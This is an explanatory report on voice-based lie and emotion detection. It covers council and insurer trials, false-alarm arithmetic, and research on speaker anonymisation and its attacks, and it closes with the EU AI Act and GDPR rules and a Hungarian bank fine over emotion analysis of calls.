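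Staff liked being able to process simple claims quickly, but they found the beeps unreliable. Background noise set some of them off, and others seemed random. Staff thought phoning people and asking set questions did more to bring out important information.

Early reports had been enthusiastic. The head of benefits at Harrow Council in London described a huge increase in people volunteering that their income had risen or their rent had fallen, and credited "the technology and the threat of the system" (TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*). But the threat could only work on people who knew about the software, and most of the claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed did not know it had been used, even though operators read out a message about it. A fair test would have compared these calls with calls that used the same script without the software.

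After trials of voice risk analysis (VRA) on benefit claims, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently" (*Freedom of Information request 3039/2011*, 2011). The trials cost £2.16 million, and the evaluation covered 45,000 calls. The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reports that five of 23 pilots counted as successes. Three of the nine councils that tried the software on new claims said it picked out risky callers without too many false alarms. One of the 12 that used it to review existing claims judged it a success. Councils remained free to use the software (Benefits and Work's *DWP ditches lie detector plans*).

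The vendor replied that the system works when managed properly and that some councils had run it inconsistently. Inconsistent use could explain some of the failures, but a few pilots might also look successful by luck or because staff asked better questions.

The trials provide little evidence about the people the software misjudged. Adams and colleagues could not find enough honest claimants with a high-risk result to include their views. The councils they studied had also excluded many elderly people, people with learning disabilities or mental health problems, and people from abroad. One British trial reported difficulties with people whose first language was not English, according to *Detecting Deception* (2011), a briefing from Parliament's science office, POST.

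### False alarms on insurance claims

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, and a voice tool is right 70% of the time about both honest and fraudulent claimants. It flags 35 of the fraudulent claims and 285 of the 950 honest ones. The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent is

$$\frac{35}{35 + 285} \approx 11\%$$

Nearly nine in ten of the claimants the tool flags are honest, and it misses 15 frauds. For half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent, the tool would have to be right 95% of the time about both honest and fraudulent claimants.

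A tool whose flags are usually wrong can still pay for itself, as with the tobacco flags in life insurance. Checking the 320 flagged claims would find 35 frauds, while checking 320 claims at random would find only about 16. But here no laboratory test can quickly clear the honest claimants, who may face a delay or an interview about a burglary they really suffered.

The 70% figure is also too optimistic an assumption, because it corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.05, far above anything LVA achieved in the laboratory. At its laboratory rates, LVA would flag about 24 fraudulent claims and 475 honest ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

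### Insurers' use of voice screening

British insurers used voice analysis on motor and household claims for several years before 2011. Callers might hear only that the company could record the call "for training or monitoring purposes". Allianz had decided at the time that the technology was not cost-effective, and worried that customers would feel under suspicion. Zurich avoided it for similar reasons.

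Clearspeed now lists both companies among its client stories. During an Allianz claim, an automated system asks the customer yes-or-no questions and gives a risk rating. A training module, *Guidance for Motor Claims Handlers*, teaches staff which callers to put through Clearspeed and what to do after each result, which shows that at least one motor insurer uses it routinely.

Allianz found £92.6 million of fraud in the UK in the first half of 2025, in more than 15,800 cases, according to Clearspeed's *Chief claims officer lifts the lid on how Allianz caught £93m*. That total covers all the fraud Allianz detected, and the share found with Clearspeed's tool is unknown. In Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech*, a US congressman treats the whole sum as proof of the technology's power. Another insurer, Zego, renewed its contract with Clearspeed in October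 2025, and the announcement claimed average fraud savings of £550 per claim (Business Wire's *Leading UK Insurtech Zego Extends Partnership With Clearspeed* (2025)).

Renewals suggest that insurers find the product useful, but counts of detected fraud can mislead even the insurer. If investigators examine only flagged claims, all the fraud they find will be among those claims, even if the tool flags claims at random. To find out whether the tool works, an insurer would have to investigate a random sample of the claims it rated low-risk just as thoroughly.

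Clearspeed's chief executive, Alex Martin, says in Deutsche Bank's *Can artificial intelligence enable trust?* that insurers never refuse a claim because of a high-risk rating, but may pay one immediately because of a low-risk rating. Human review protects honest claimants from automatic refusal, provided the reviewer doesn't treat the rating as evidence. It doesn't catch liars with low ratings, because their claims can be paid without review.

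The company also denies that its product detects lies. McHenry (2022), in *Speaking of a new and better way*, says the product does not use voice stress, emotions or hesitations. Yet Martin says an inaccurate answer causes a "neurophysiological reaction that manifests in speech", which is essentially the theory behind lie detectors. Avoiding the term "lie detector" may help the company sell to employers, since American statutes restrict employers' use of them.

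LVA is also still on sale. iOCO's *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a South African reseller's press release, promotes a version called AuthentIQ for insurance claims, job applicants and staff who transport cash. It says AuthentIQ is not a lie detector, but also that customers can use it "like a polygraph". It reports "potential fraud or dishonesty" in 25% of the insurance claims tested, but this is the share the tool flagged, not the share investigators confirmed as fraud. Those shares can differ widely, as with the hypothetical tool above, which flags 32% of claims when only 5% are fraudulent.

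### Soldiers, borders and prisons

Clearspeed's first major customer was US Special Operations Command. In 2018 the company screened 715 Afghan commando recruits in less than 20 hours to find people who might attack American troops. Fox Business reports that several recruits with high-risk ratings later deserted. We would need to know how many recruits had high-risk ratings, and how many of the others also deserted, to judge whether the ratings predicted desertion.

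Clearspeed claims more than 95% accuracy in this project, but if infiltrators were rare, a program that cleared everyone could have matched that. So the published figures don't show that the software the army used could recognise an attacker.

The Uganda Wildlife Authority and a rhino charity used the same technology to question more than 600 rangers and recruits about poaching. A false alarm could put an honest ranger under suspicion or keep an honest recruit from being hired.

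Clearspeed markets its voice screening for border use, but there is little evidence that any border agency has adopted it. *Optimizing Risk Screening for Customs and Border Protection*, published by the company, promotes the product for ports of entry and visa applications. Clearspeed spent about $272,500 on federal lobbying in 2025, and two Republican congressmen have suggested using such tools at the border.

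Border screening would be especially difficult because attackers are so rare. If ten of a million travellers planned an attack and a tool correctly classified 80% of attackers and 80% of innocent travellers, it would flag eight attackers and about 200,000 innocent people. One flagged traveller in 25,000 would be an attacker. Many travellers would also be speaking a second language or one the developers had not tested the tool on. Harnsberger and colleagues noted in 2009 that nobody had tested voice-based lie detection on speakers of other languages.

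Fox Business also lists US intelligence agencies among Clearspeed's customers. Clearspeed's product relies on answers to its own yes-or-no questions, so the listing is not evidence that the agencies score intercepted conversations. Software that works on ordinary recordings, as LVA is meant to, could score such conversations without the speakers' knowledge.

Much of what is publicly known about government voice collection concerns identifying speakers, not judging their state of mind. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that Chinese police were building a national database of voice samples, and The Intercept reported in 2019 that American prisons had collected voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of prisoners. A voiceprint can help show who made a call, but it does not show whether the caller was angry, lying or planning violence. Researchers can check how accurately voiceprints identify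 people by using recordings of known speakers.

Identifying the speaker could still make such scoring more harmful. A prison that records calls and knows who is speaking could run an emotion or deception program on the recordings and add the results to each prisoner's file. A prisoner who sounded furious because his daughter was ill might then have a threat score on record without knowing about it or having a chance to explain.

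## Can technical measures stop the inference?

Technical measures can make it harder to infer identity or emotion from a shared recording, but they can't stop a company that holds the original from doing so. How much a measure helps depends on who is listening. In the late parcel example, the listener might be an eavesdropper who intercepts the call, an outside analytics company that gets the recording from the shop, or the shop itself, if it scores its own calls.

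| Measure | Against an eavesdropper | Against an outside analytics company | Against an employer that controls the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the call | Hides what the speakers say and how they say it | No help, since the company gets a readable copy | No help |
| Disguising the speaker's voice | Partly hides identity | Partly hides identity | No help |
| Filtering emotion out of the sound | Partly hides tone | Partly hides tone | No help |
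| Sending only a transcript | Hides tone but not words | Hides tone but not words | No help if the employer keeps the audio |
| Deleting old recordings | Leaves less to steal | Leaves less to analyse later | Helps only if the employer does it |

The caller speaks into her own phone, so she could in principle filter her voice before it reaches the shop. The agent can't, because his employer owns the headset, phone system and recordings. Even if he found a way to make his voice less expressive, the software might give him a lower score for lacking empathy.

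### How speaker anonymisation works

Speaker anonymisation alters a recording so that nobody can identify the speaker, while keeping the words usable. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe dozens of such systems in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*. One of them works as follows:

1. It converts the recording into a sequence of speech sounds and measures the pitch, loudness and length of each one.
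2. A neural network summarises what is distinctive about the voice as a list of numbers.
3. Another network invents a list for a speaker who doesn't exist. The system accepts the new list only if it differs enough from the original.
4. The system multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, so a pitch of 200 cycles per second could end up anywhere from 120 to 280.
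5. A speech synthesiser combines the speech sounds, their original lengths, the altered pitch and loudness, and the invented voice into a new recording.

These changes target identity, and some emotion usually remains in the speech. Many systems keep the original timing and much of the rise and fall in pitch, and the networks that extract the speech content also pick up emotion. In *Listen to the Features*, Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026) trained a system only to preserve content. The result sounded robotic, but a standard emotion-recognition program still had an unweighted average recall of 43% on four emotions, compared with 71% on the original recordings and 25% for guessing.

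### The VoicePrivacy Challenges

In the VoicePrivacy Challenges, held since 2020, research teams compete to build the best anonymisation systems. The 2024 edition was the first to require systems to preserve emotion, partly so that call centres could use outside speech analytics. The organisers consider this generally compatible with European data protection law, provided that nobody can link the emotion to the speaker or learn sensitive health information from it. But a shop that sends out each disguised recording under a call number and gets back an emotion score could link that score to the agent in seconds by looking up who took the call.

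The contest measured the share of words that speech recognition got wrong, the recall on four emotions, and how well an attacker could match a disguised clip to known recordings of the speaker. The attacker's program gives each pair of voices a similarity score and declares a match above some threshold *θ*. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common:

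$$\text{EER} = P_{\text{false match}}(\theta) = P_{\text{missed match}}(\theta)$$

An equal error rate of 0% means the attacker is always right, and 50% means the attacker is guessing. The organisers assumed a capable attacker who has a copy of the anonymisation system, runs many recordings through it and trains a speaker recognition program on the output.

| System | Equal error rate | Words wrong | Emotion recall |
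|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recordings) | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| T9, which blends features of several voices | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T10-2, which re-encodes the speech with a new identity | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| T8-5, which chooses at random between voice conversion and the method below | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T8-1, which transcribes the speech and reads it out in a synthetic voice | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

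The thirteen teams submitted 36 systems, and only six reached an equal error rate of 40%. T10-2 appears to offer the best compromise, but its developers broke a rule about preparing the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attack.

The 31% figure for emotion is probably too low as a measure of what someone could find out, because the emotion program was trained only on original recordings. A company that wanted to detect emotion could retrain its program on disguised speech, just as the attacker trying to identify the speaker does. Training only on original recordings makes sense if the aim is to check that ordinary analytics software still works.

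Both sets of recordings are easier than real calls. The identity test used clean recordings of people reading audiobooks, and the emotion test used conversations between ten actors. The average also combines different results for women and men, whose equal error rates on the original recordings were 8.8% and 0.4% respectively.

### Stronger attackers

A later contest, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), invited teams to break seven of these systems, including T8-5 and T10-2. It showed that much of the earlier protection had come from the original attacker's weakness. The four best systems from 2024 had all scored at least 40% against that attacker, but Tomashenko and colleagues report that they fell to roughly 20% against the new ones.

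An equal error rate of 20% also describes matching a single clip, whereas an analytics company may know that many clips come from the same person. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width and errors on different clips are unrelated, averaging the scores of *n* clips gives

$$\text{EER}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{EER}_1)\right)$$

Combining four clips would cut the 20% error rate to about 5%, close to the first attacker's error rate on single clips of undisguised speech. In practice, errors are partly shared between clips, so the drop would be smaller, but a call-centre agent supplies hundreds of clips a week.

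Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, tested the same seven systems with a measure that does not depend on a threshold. They compared each disguised clip with reference recordings of 40 people and noted how high the true speaker ranked. If the true speaker comes in position *k* for a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of clips, a clip at that rank discloses

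$$\log_2(N p_k)$$

bits of information about identity, where *N* is the number of people. Perfect protection would put the true speaker first for one clip in 40, which discloses nothing. If it happened for one in five, each such clip would disclose three of the 5.3 bits needed to single out one person among 40. Speakers disguised by T10-2 were still frequently identifiable. For six of the seven systems, a network trained to focus on cues such as rhythm, speaking style and accent put the true speaker first more often than one that relied more on timbre.

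This result is awkward for anyone who wants to hide a speaker's identity but keep the emotion, because rhythm and pace carry both. Removing them protects the speaker better but also discards much of the emotion that a call centre would pay to have analysed.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, still requires systems to preserve emotion. It includes a stronger attacker, pretrained on about 9,000 hours of converted speech. The attacker must also compare voices across genders, since a disguise may turn a woman's voice into a man's. A second track covers French, Spanish, English and German. One of the organisers' systems had an equal error rate of 34% in 2024 and 21% under the new rules. The rate fell to 17% after the organisers fixed a bug and updated the list of comparisons, according to figures in the paper by Schneider and colleagues.

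In the multilingual track, one of the organisers' systems replaces the original pitch, loudness and timing with values derived from a transcript. Its equal error rate averaged 41%, and emotion recall fell to 25%, no better than guessing. But speech recognition got 22% of the words wrong in its output, compared with 6% in the original recordings.

*LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that anonymises speech during a live call, adding a delay of half a second and keeping emotion recall at 44%. Its equal error rate was 32% against the 2024 attacker and 18% against the 2026 one. The researchers caution that the two figures are not directly comparable because the tests differ, but anyone choosing such a system should rely on the lower one.

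### Methods that hide emotion

A smaller line of research tries to remove the emotion itself. Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019), in *Emotionless*, proposed a filter between a voice assistant's user and the company's servers. It trains one neural network to turn emotional speech into neutral speech and another to turn neutral speech back into emotional speech. The training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{cyc}}$$

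The first term is small when the output passes for a real recording of the intended kind. The second is small when a clip that goes through both networks comes back unchanged, and *λ* sets the weight of this term.

An emotion recognition program's accuracy fell by 96% on the filtered clips. However, speech recognition got 35% of the words wrong, or about four of the twelve in "I've waited in since eight o'clock and nobody has told me anything." The remaining words might still show that the caller is annoyed. The filter also left the speaker almost as recognisable as before, so it does the opposite of what the VoicePrivacy systems do.

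The test used only about 40 clips of actors, and the researchers did not retrain the emotion program on filtered speech. An attacker who did so might recover a good deal of the emotional information. The second term in the training also rewards the first network for leaving traces of the original emotion, because the other network cannot restore the clip without them. Aloufi and colleagues left filtering the words to future work.

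In *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) changed the pitch and tempo of recordings, which anyone can do with a phone app. They tested altered clips from a few actors on a small neural network and on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and conclude that both consistently failed to infer the emotion.

The detailed results are less encouraging. On 36 altered clips of one actress performing six emotions, the network identified the emotion correctly ten times and GPT-4o nine times, somewhat better than the six expected from guessing. Twelve of the 36 rows of results are identical to rows for an actress from a different dataset, including the settings that were supposed to be random, so the figures may contain copying errors.

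These changes are also easy to undo. If someone slows a clip to 80% of its speed, an attacker can restore it by playing it at 125% speed. An attacker who doesn't know the setting could try a few dozen combinations, or train a program on clips with many different settings. Soumik and colleagues tested neither attack, and plan to study reversal later. Changing the pitch and tempo leaves the words intact, so a transcript would be as revealing as before.

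Adversarial noise is sound designed to make a program give the wrong answer while people can still follow the speech. The DARE-GP system uses genetic programming (repeated random variation and selection) to find sounds that mislead the emotion recognition in smart speakers. This noise exploits the weaknesses of particular programs, so a company could train a new program on noisy clips to get around it. It also doesn't stop a program from analyzing the words. Enough ordinary noise will defeat almost any program, but it also prevents people from understanding the speaker, as did the noise used against the Gifts profiling system.

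Other filters try to separate a recording into parts and pass on only what an approved task needs. A user might allow speech recognition but not gender or emotion detection. Soumik and colleagues point out that many of these systems need a lot of computation, and that some require users to choose privacy levels without knowing what the settings mean.

Research on hiding personality is scarcer still. The VoicePrivacy Challenges, *Emotionless* and the pitch-and-tempo study did not test it. Disguising a voice would probably change how extraverted the speaker seems to strangers, since loudness and speed affect that impression. However, the interview programs that Hickman and colleagues built relied mainly on words for every trait except extraversion, and disguising a voice does not change the words.

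### Identifying people from inferred attributes

Guesses about a speaker's traits can also reveal who the speaker is. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia, 2026), a Radboud University study from the Netherlands, inferred the gender, age group, accent and profession of 72 celebrities from YouTube recordings. With hundreds of clips per person, the study's programs were right about gender 99% of the time, age group 83%, accent 75% and profession 60%.

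The inferred attributes made 23 speakers (31.9%) unique, meaning no one else in the group had the same combination. The true attributes made 28 (38.9%) unique, so the programs' mistakes reduced the number slightly. But the mistakes did not reliably protect people, because the number who shared their combination with fewer than four others rose from 47 with the true attributes to 49 with the inferred ones.

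A consistently wrong label can identify someone as well as a correct one. If software always labels a Danish agent as Dutch and gives no other agent that label, a recording labelled "Dutch" is probably his.

The researchers then tried to identify each speaker from one new clip by comparing its inferred attributes with those inferred from known recordings. They succeeded 33% of the time on original speech, compared with 1.4% for guessing. On clips disguised by four of the VoicePrivacy organisers' systems, they succeeded 18% to 29% of the time. Their programs had never been trained on disguised speech, so an attacker who retrained them on it could do better.

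One set of Rahman and colleagues' results is hard to accept as reported. When they compared disguised clips with the speakers' true attributes, they report 42% success for one system. A match requires all four inferred attributes to be right, so the success rate should be no higher than 36%, the share of those clips on which the program got age right. The researchers may have left out clips that matched nobody.

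Seventy-two people is also a small group. The four attributes allow 1,044 combinations, so few people in a crowd of 100,000 would be unique. But a call centre with 300 agents is closer in size to the study, and its shift records would narrow the search further. The study did not use emotion or personality. A stable personality score would divide the group into smaller sets, while a passing mood would be much less useful for identifying someone.

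### Sharing and keeping less

The shop could give outsiders less to analyse by sending an analytics company only a transcript. The company then couldn't hear that the agent has a cold or mistake a hoarse voice for an unfriendly one. Results from T8-1, which turns speech into text and back, suggest how much of the sound of emotion this removes. Emotion recall fell to 31%, and the program recognised almost none of the sad clips.

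But that program was built to analyse sound, and tests of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on emotion and PersonaTAB on personality showed that a language model can work almost as well from the words alone. The transcript of the parcel call would still include the caller's name and order number. Software can remove these, but Tomashenko and colleagues warn that the surrounding sentences may still reveal sensitive information.

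A phone or headset can also process the speech itself and send only the result. If the caller's phone turned her speech into a request to redeliver order 4417 on Thursday, the shop would learn nothing about her voice. If the phone sent "angry, 58%", the inference would still be made, but on the phone. Schneider and colleagues hope to disguise voices during recording, so that no original would need to exist. They therefore kept their system small, at about 99 million parameters, roughly an eightieth as many as Qwen2-Audio. Both approaches depend on whoever controls the device, who decides what it sends.

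Deleting recordings protects against inferences nobody has thought of yet. A shop that recorded calls in 2019 could not have used an audio language model to guess the callers' incomes, but if it kept the recordings, it can do so now. For an agent who handles 700 calls a month, deleting recordings after one month leaves about 700 to analyse, compared with 42,000 if the company keeps them for five years. The company must also delete the copies it sent to vendors and any scores or voiceprints made from the recordings. In some places the law requires companies to limit what they keep, but an agent usually can't check whether they have complied.

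Federated learning trains software without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. Each device adjusts a shared model using its own recordings and sends back only the adjustments, which a central computer combines. This keeps the raw audio from the model's developer, but Soumik and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can infer personal attributes from the adjustments. Adding random noise to the adjustments reduces this leak. Even without any leak, the training may produce a better emotion recognition program, which the agent's employer could then use to score him.

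## What do European and British law allow?

An employer in the European Union may not use software to infer its employees' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It may use such software on customers if it tells them, and it may score transcripts of what employees or customers said. The UK has no such ban and relies on general rules about personal data and discrimination.

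The ban comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act, which forbids a few uses of AI and labels others "high-risk". Developers and users of high-risk systems have duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The rules depend on what the software is for, so one program can fall under several of them. If the parcel company were in the EU, the Act would apply roughly as follows.

| What the company infers | From | Treatment under the AI Act |
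|---|---|---|
| The agent's anger | His voice | Banned |
| The agent's politeness, for his appraisal | A transcript | High-risk |
| The caller's anger | Her voice | High-risk, and the company must tell her |
| The caller's anger | A transcript | No specific rule |
| A job applicant's personality | Voice or transcript | High-risk |
| The caller's personality, for advertising | Her voice | Probably a duty to tell her |

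### The legal definition of emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list voice among the sources of such data, along with gait, keystrokes and heartbeat. Software can meet the definition without identifying the speaker.

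"Emotion" has a broad meaning here. The Act's examples include anger, satisfaction and amusement, and under the draft, a vendor can't escape the rules by calling anger an "attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count, and neither does noting that someone raised their voice, unless the software uses this to infer an emotion. A warning that an agent is speaking too fast, like the one Cogito showed at Humana, would therefore not be covered, but Cogito's "empathy cue" probably would be.

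Text is the largest gap, because under the draft, software that infers emotion from typed text doesn't use biometric data. A call transcript that contains only the words would probably be treated the same way, even though software makes it from a voice. A transcript that also marks pauses, laughter and interruptions, like the descriptions PersonaTAB produced, is a harder case, because these are features of how someone speaks.

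The gap matters because an employer could stop analysing the sound of speech, keep most of the capability and stay outside the ban. Tests by Bellver-Soler and colleagues showed that much of the signal is in the words.

### The ban at work and in education

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on it. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that these are not binding, but they are still the best guide to how authorities will read the law.

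The ban applies to employers as well as vendors, and covers the whole employment relationship "from recruitment to dismissal", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. It also covers people who work from home. Examples in the guidelines include call centres that track employees' emotions by voice, and software that monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls (HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*). Employers may use such tools for personal training, as long as they don't share the results with human resources staff. For example, a call-centre agent could use one to practise sounding calmer, but the employer couldn't pass his score to the person who decides his bonus.

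The same ban covers schools, universities and their admissions procedures. But CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotion detection in an online language course as an example of permitted use, presumably because the learner is a customer.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from a think tank, explains that "safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. Medical use means therapy with approved devices, not general monitoring of stress or burnout. An EU employer therefore couldn't defend scoring the emotion in agents' voices as a wellbeing measure. Detecting tiredness is lawful under the Act because fatigue is a physical state. But a tired agent and a miserable one may both speak slowly and quietly, so software that lawfully detects fatigue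 would need little change to infer emotion unlawfully.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers lie detection. The definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside the ban, whereas the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers both. If an employer used layered voice analysis to check whether an applicant meant to steal, the vendor could argue that the software infers an intention and so is not banned. That argument would be weaker if the software works by detecting stress or fear.

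### One recording, two speakers

A call centre may analyse its customers' emotions but not its employees', even when both are on the same recording. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* points out that a single analytics program often processes both sides of a call. The Commission's guidelines deal only briefly with such mixed settings, requiring that the company track no employees and have sufficient safeguards.

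Many phone systems record the agent and the caller on separate channels, so a company can send only the caller's voice to the emotion program. But its managers could then compare agents by how angry their callers are, on average, at the end of a call. This scores the agents without inferring their emotions, so the wording of the ban doesn't seem to cover it. The comparison could still be unfair, since an agent who handles lost parcels gets angrier callers.

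### High-risk uses

The Commission's draft gives as an example of high-risk emotion recognition call-centre software that analyses customers' vocal tone, pitch and volume to measure satisfaction or to decide when to pass an angry caller to a person. Such software is still high-risk if a human checks the result. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as behaviour, health or reliability.

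Software that scores staff is also high-risk, whether it uses sound or text. According to the European Commission, a system falls into this category if it monitors or evaluates workers' performance, even if the score never affects pay. Tools that help workers without pressing them to produce more are exempt, provided that only the worker sees the alerts. Most commercial call-scoring products would not qualify for this exemption, because they are sold partly on the dashboard they give managers.

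Other uses from earlier sections also appear on the high-risk list:

- assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
- deciding who is eligible for public benefits
- lie detectors and similar tools for the police and for migration and border authorities

Car insurance is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a car insurer that screens claimants' voices for signs of dishonesty would come under the high-risk rules only if dishonesty counts as an emotion or intention. A vendor that denies detecting either, as Clearspeed denies using emotions, would presumably dispute that the rules apply.

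Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, use suitable training data and state its accuracy. Employers must tell workers before using one. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could honestly report 43% accuracy over eight emotions and still sell the product. The voice-based lie detectors that performed at chance level in independent tests might struggle to show the "appropriate" accuracy the Act requires, but the Act doesn't ban them by name.

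General-purpose audio models complicate this, because a manager can ask one about a caller's mood even if its developer never intended that use. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, under the draft guidance, developers of such models must either consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts or take on the high-risk duties. A company that ignores the exclusion can become legally responsible as if it were the developer.

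### Telling people

Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines transparency AI generated content*. A caller who hears "We may record this call for training purposes" would not learn that software is estimating her mood. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that giving notice doesn't make the analysis lawful, so an employer who puts up a sign is still subject to the ban.

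The duty to tell callers about the analysis helps them less than it might. The woman with the late parcel learns about the analysis only after she has dialled, and she cannot call another company instead because only the shop can find her parcel.

### Where personality fits

Personality is neither an emotion nor an intention, so the ban does not cover inferring it from a voice. The Act also bans AI that uses biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. It treats similar inferences about health and ethnic origin as high-risk, but neither list includes the Big Five personality traits.

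Most uses still fall under the rules because of the purpose of the inference. The Commission's draft treats scoring applicants' spoken or written answers and assigning tasks based on personality tests as high-risk. A bank or life insurer that used personality to judge a customer would also be covered. An online shop that sorted callers into extraverts and introverts to choose their advertisements would not fall under the high-risk rules. It would probably still have to tell callers it was doing this, because the notice duty also covers "biometric categorisation", the assigning of people to categories based on their biometric data.

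Oddly, this means an EU employer may not use an applicant's voice to infer that she is nervous today, but may use it to infer that she is a nervous person if the employer meets the duties for high-risk systems. The second inference does more lasting damage, although software barely predicts self-reported neuroticism scores.

### The 2026 delay and enforcement

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them. The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and it took effect on 27 July (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The dates that matter for voice analysis are now:

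| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition, hiring, staff monitoring, credit and insurance | 2 December 2027 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the new law did not change the existing bans. Until December 2027, the Act requires a company that scores its callers' moods to do little more than tell them. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early. According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the Commission plans to adopt its final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026, so some of the draft's examples could still change.

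The Omnibus also makes it easier to use sensitive data to look for bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). That could help a company test whether its software misjudges disabled callers.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and consent is no defence (*Chapter II*, a guide to the Act's prohibitions). Authorities could impose penalties only from August 2025, and several governments were late in appointing those authorities. As of December 2026, no fine for emotion recognition at work appears to be public. This could mean that employers have stopped using it, that they now analyse transcripts instead, or that nobody has checked.

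### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. It therefore protects both the agent and the caller, whether the company analyses sound or text. The company needs a legal basis for each purpose, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the harm to the person. It must also explain what it does and collect no more than it needs.

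Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. "Biometric" has a narrower meaning here than in the AI Act. A voiceprint that confirms a caller's identity counts as biometric, but an emotion score from the same recording doesn't.

The difference could weaken the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the AI Act's preamble, "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, while the Commission's guidelines use the wider meaning. If a court followed the preamble strictly, emotion software that can't identify anyone would fall outside the ban. The Commission's reading is more convincing, because the narrower one would leave the ban covering very little, but the text still allows a challenge.

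A recording becomes health data when a company uses it to work out that the caller is ill, not simply because she has a cold. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can fall into a special category of personal data. A program that labels the agent "depressed" therefore needs a much stronger justification than one that labels him "sad". Because the same slow, quiet speech could produce either label, a vendor has an incentive to choose the milder one.

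It is nearly settled that the score itself is personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions about a person as well as facts. An empathy score looks much like an examiner's comment. But an earlier ruling, *YS and Others* (2014), held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data, so Kröger and colleagues argue that the law should explicitly recognise inferences as personal data.

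If an employee's empathy score is personal data, the employee can ask to see it. Getting the score corrected is harder than correcting a date of birth, because the employee can't prove that their empathy on a particular day was 80% rather than 55%.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, which could extend to call centres, if a manager cuts an agent's bonus because of a sentiment score without listening to the calls, the cut may count as an automated decision even though the manager approved it. A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), requires companies to explain clearly how they used a person's data to reach an automated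 result.

These rules may loosen. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, which had not reached final negotiations by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under one change, information would not count as personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person it relates to. An analytics firm that receives disguised recordings labelled with call numbers could then argue that it holds no personal data, even though the shop can still link each score to the agent. Another change would confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI.

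### The Hungarian bank

The clearest precedent is a case involving Budapest Bank that predates the AI Act. The bank recorded its customer service calls and used software to find keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state. Staff used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and preventing complaints, but not the analysis of voices or emotions.

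In February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000 at the time. The bank had relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and working efficiently. It had recognised in its own risk assessment that the analysis posed a high risk to people's rights, but neither that assessment nor its weighing of interests offered any real protection. Customers who didn't know about the analysis also couldn't, in practice, object to it.

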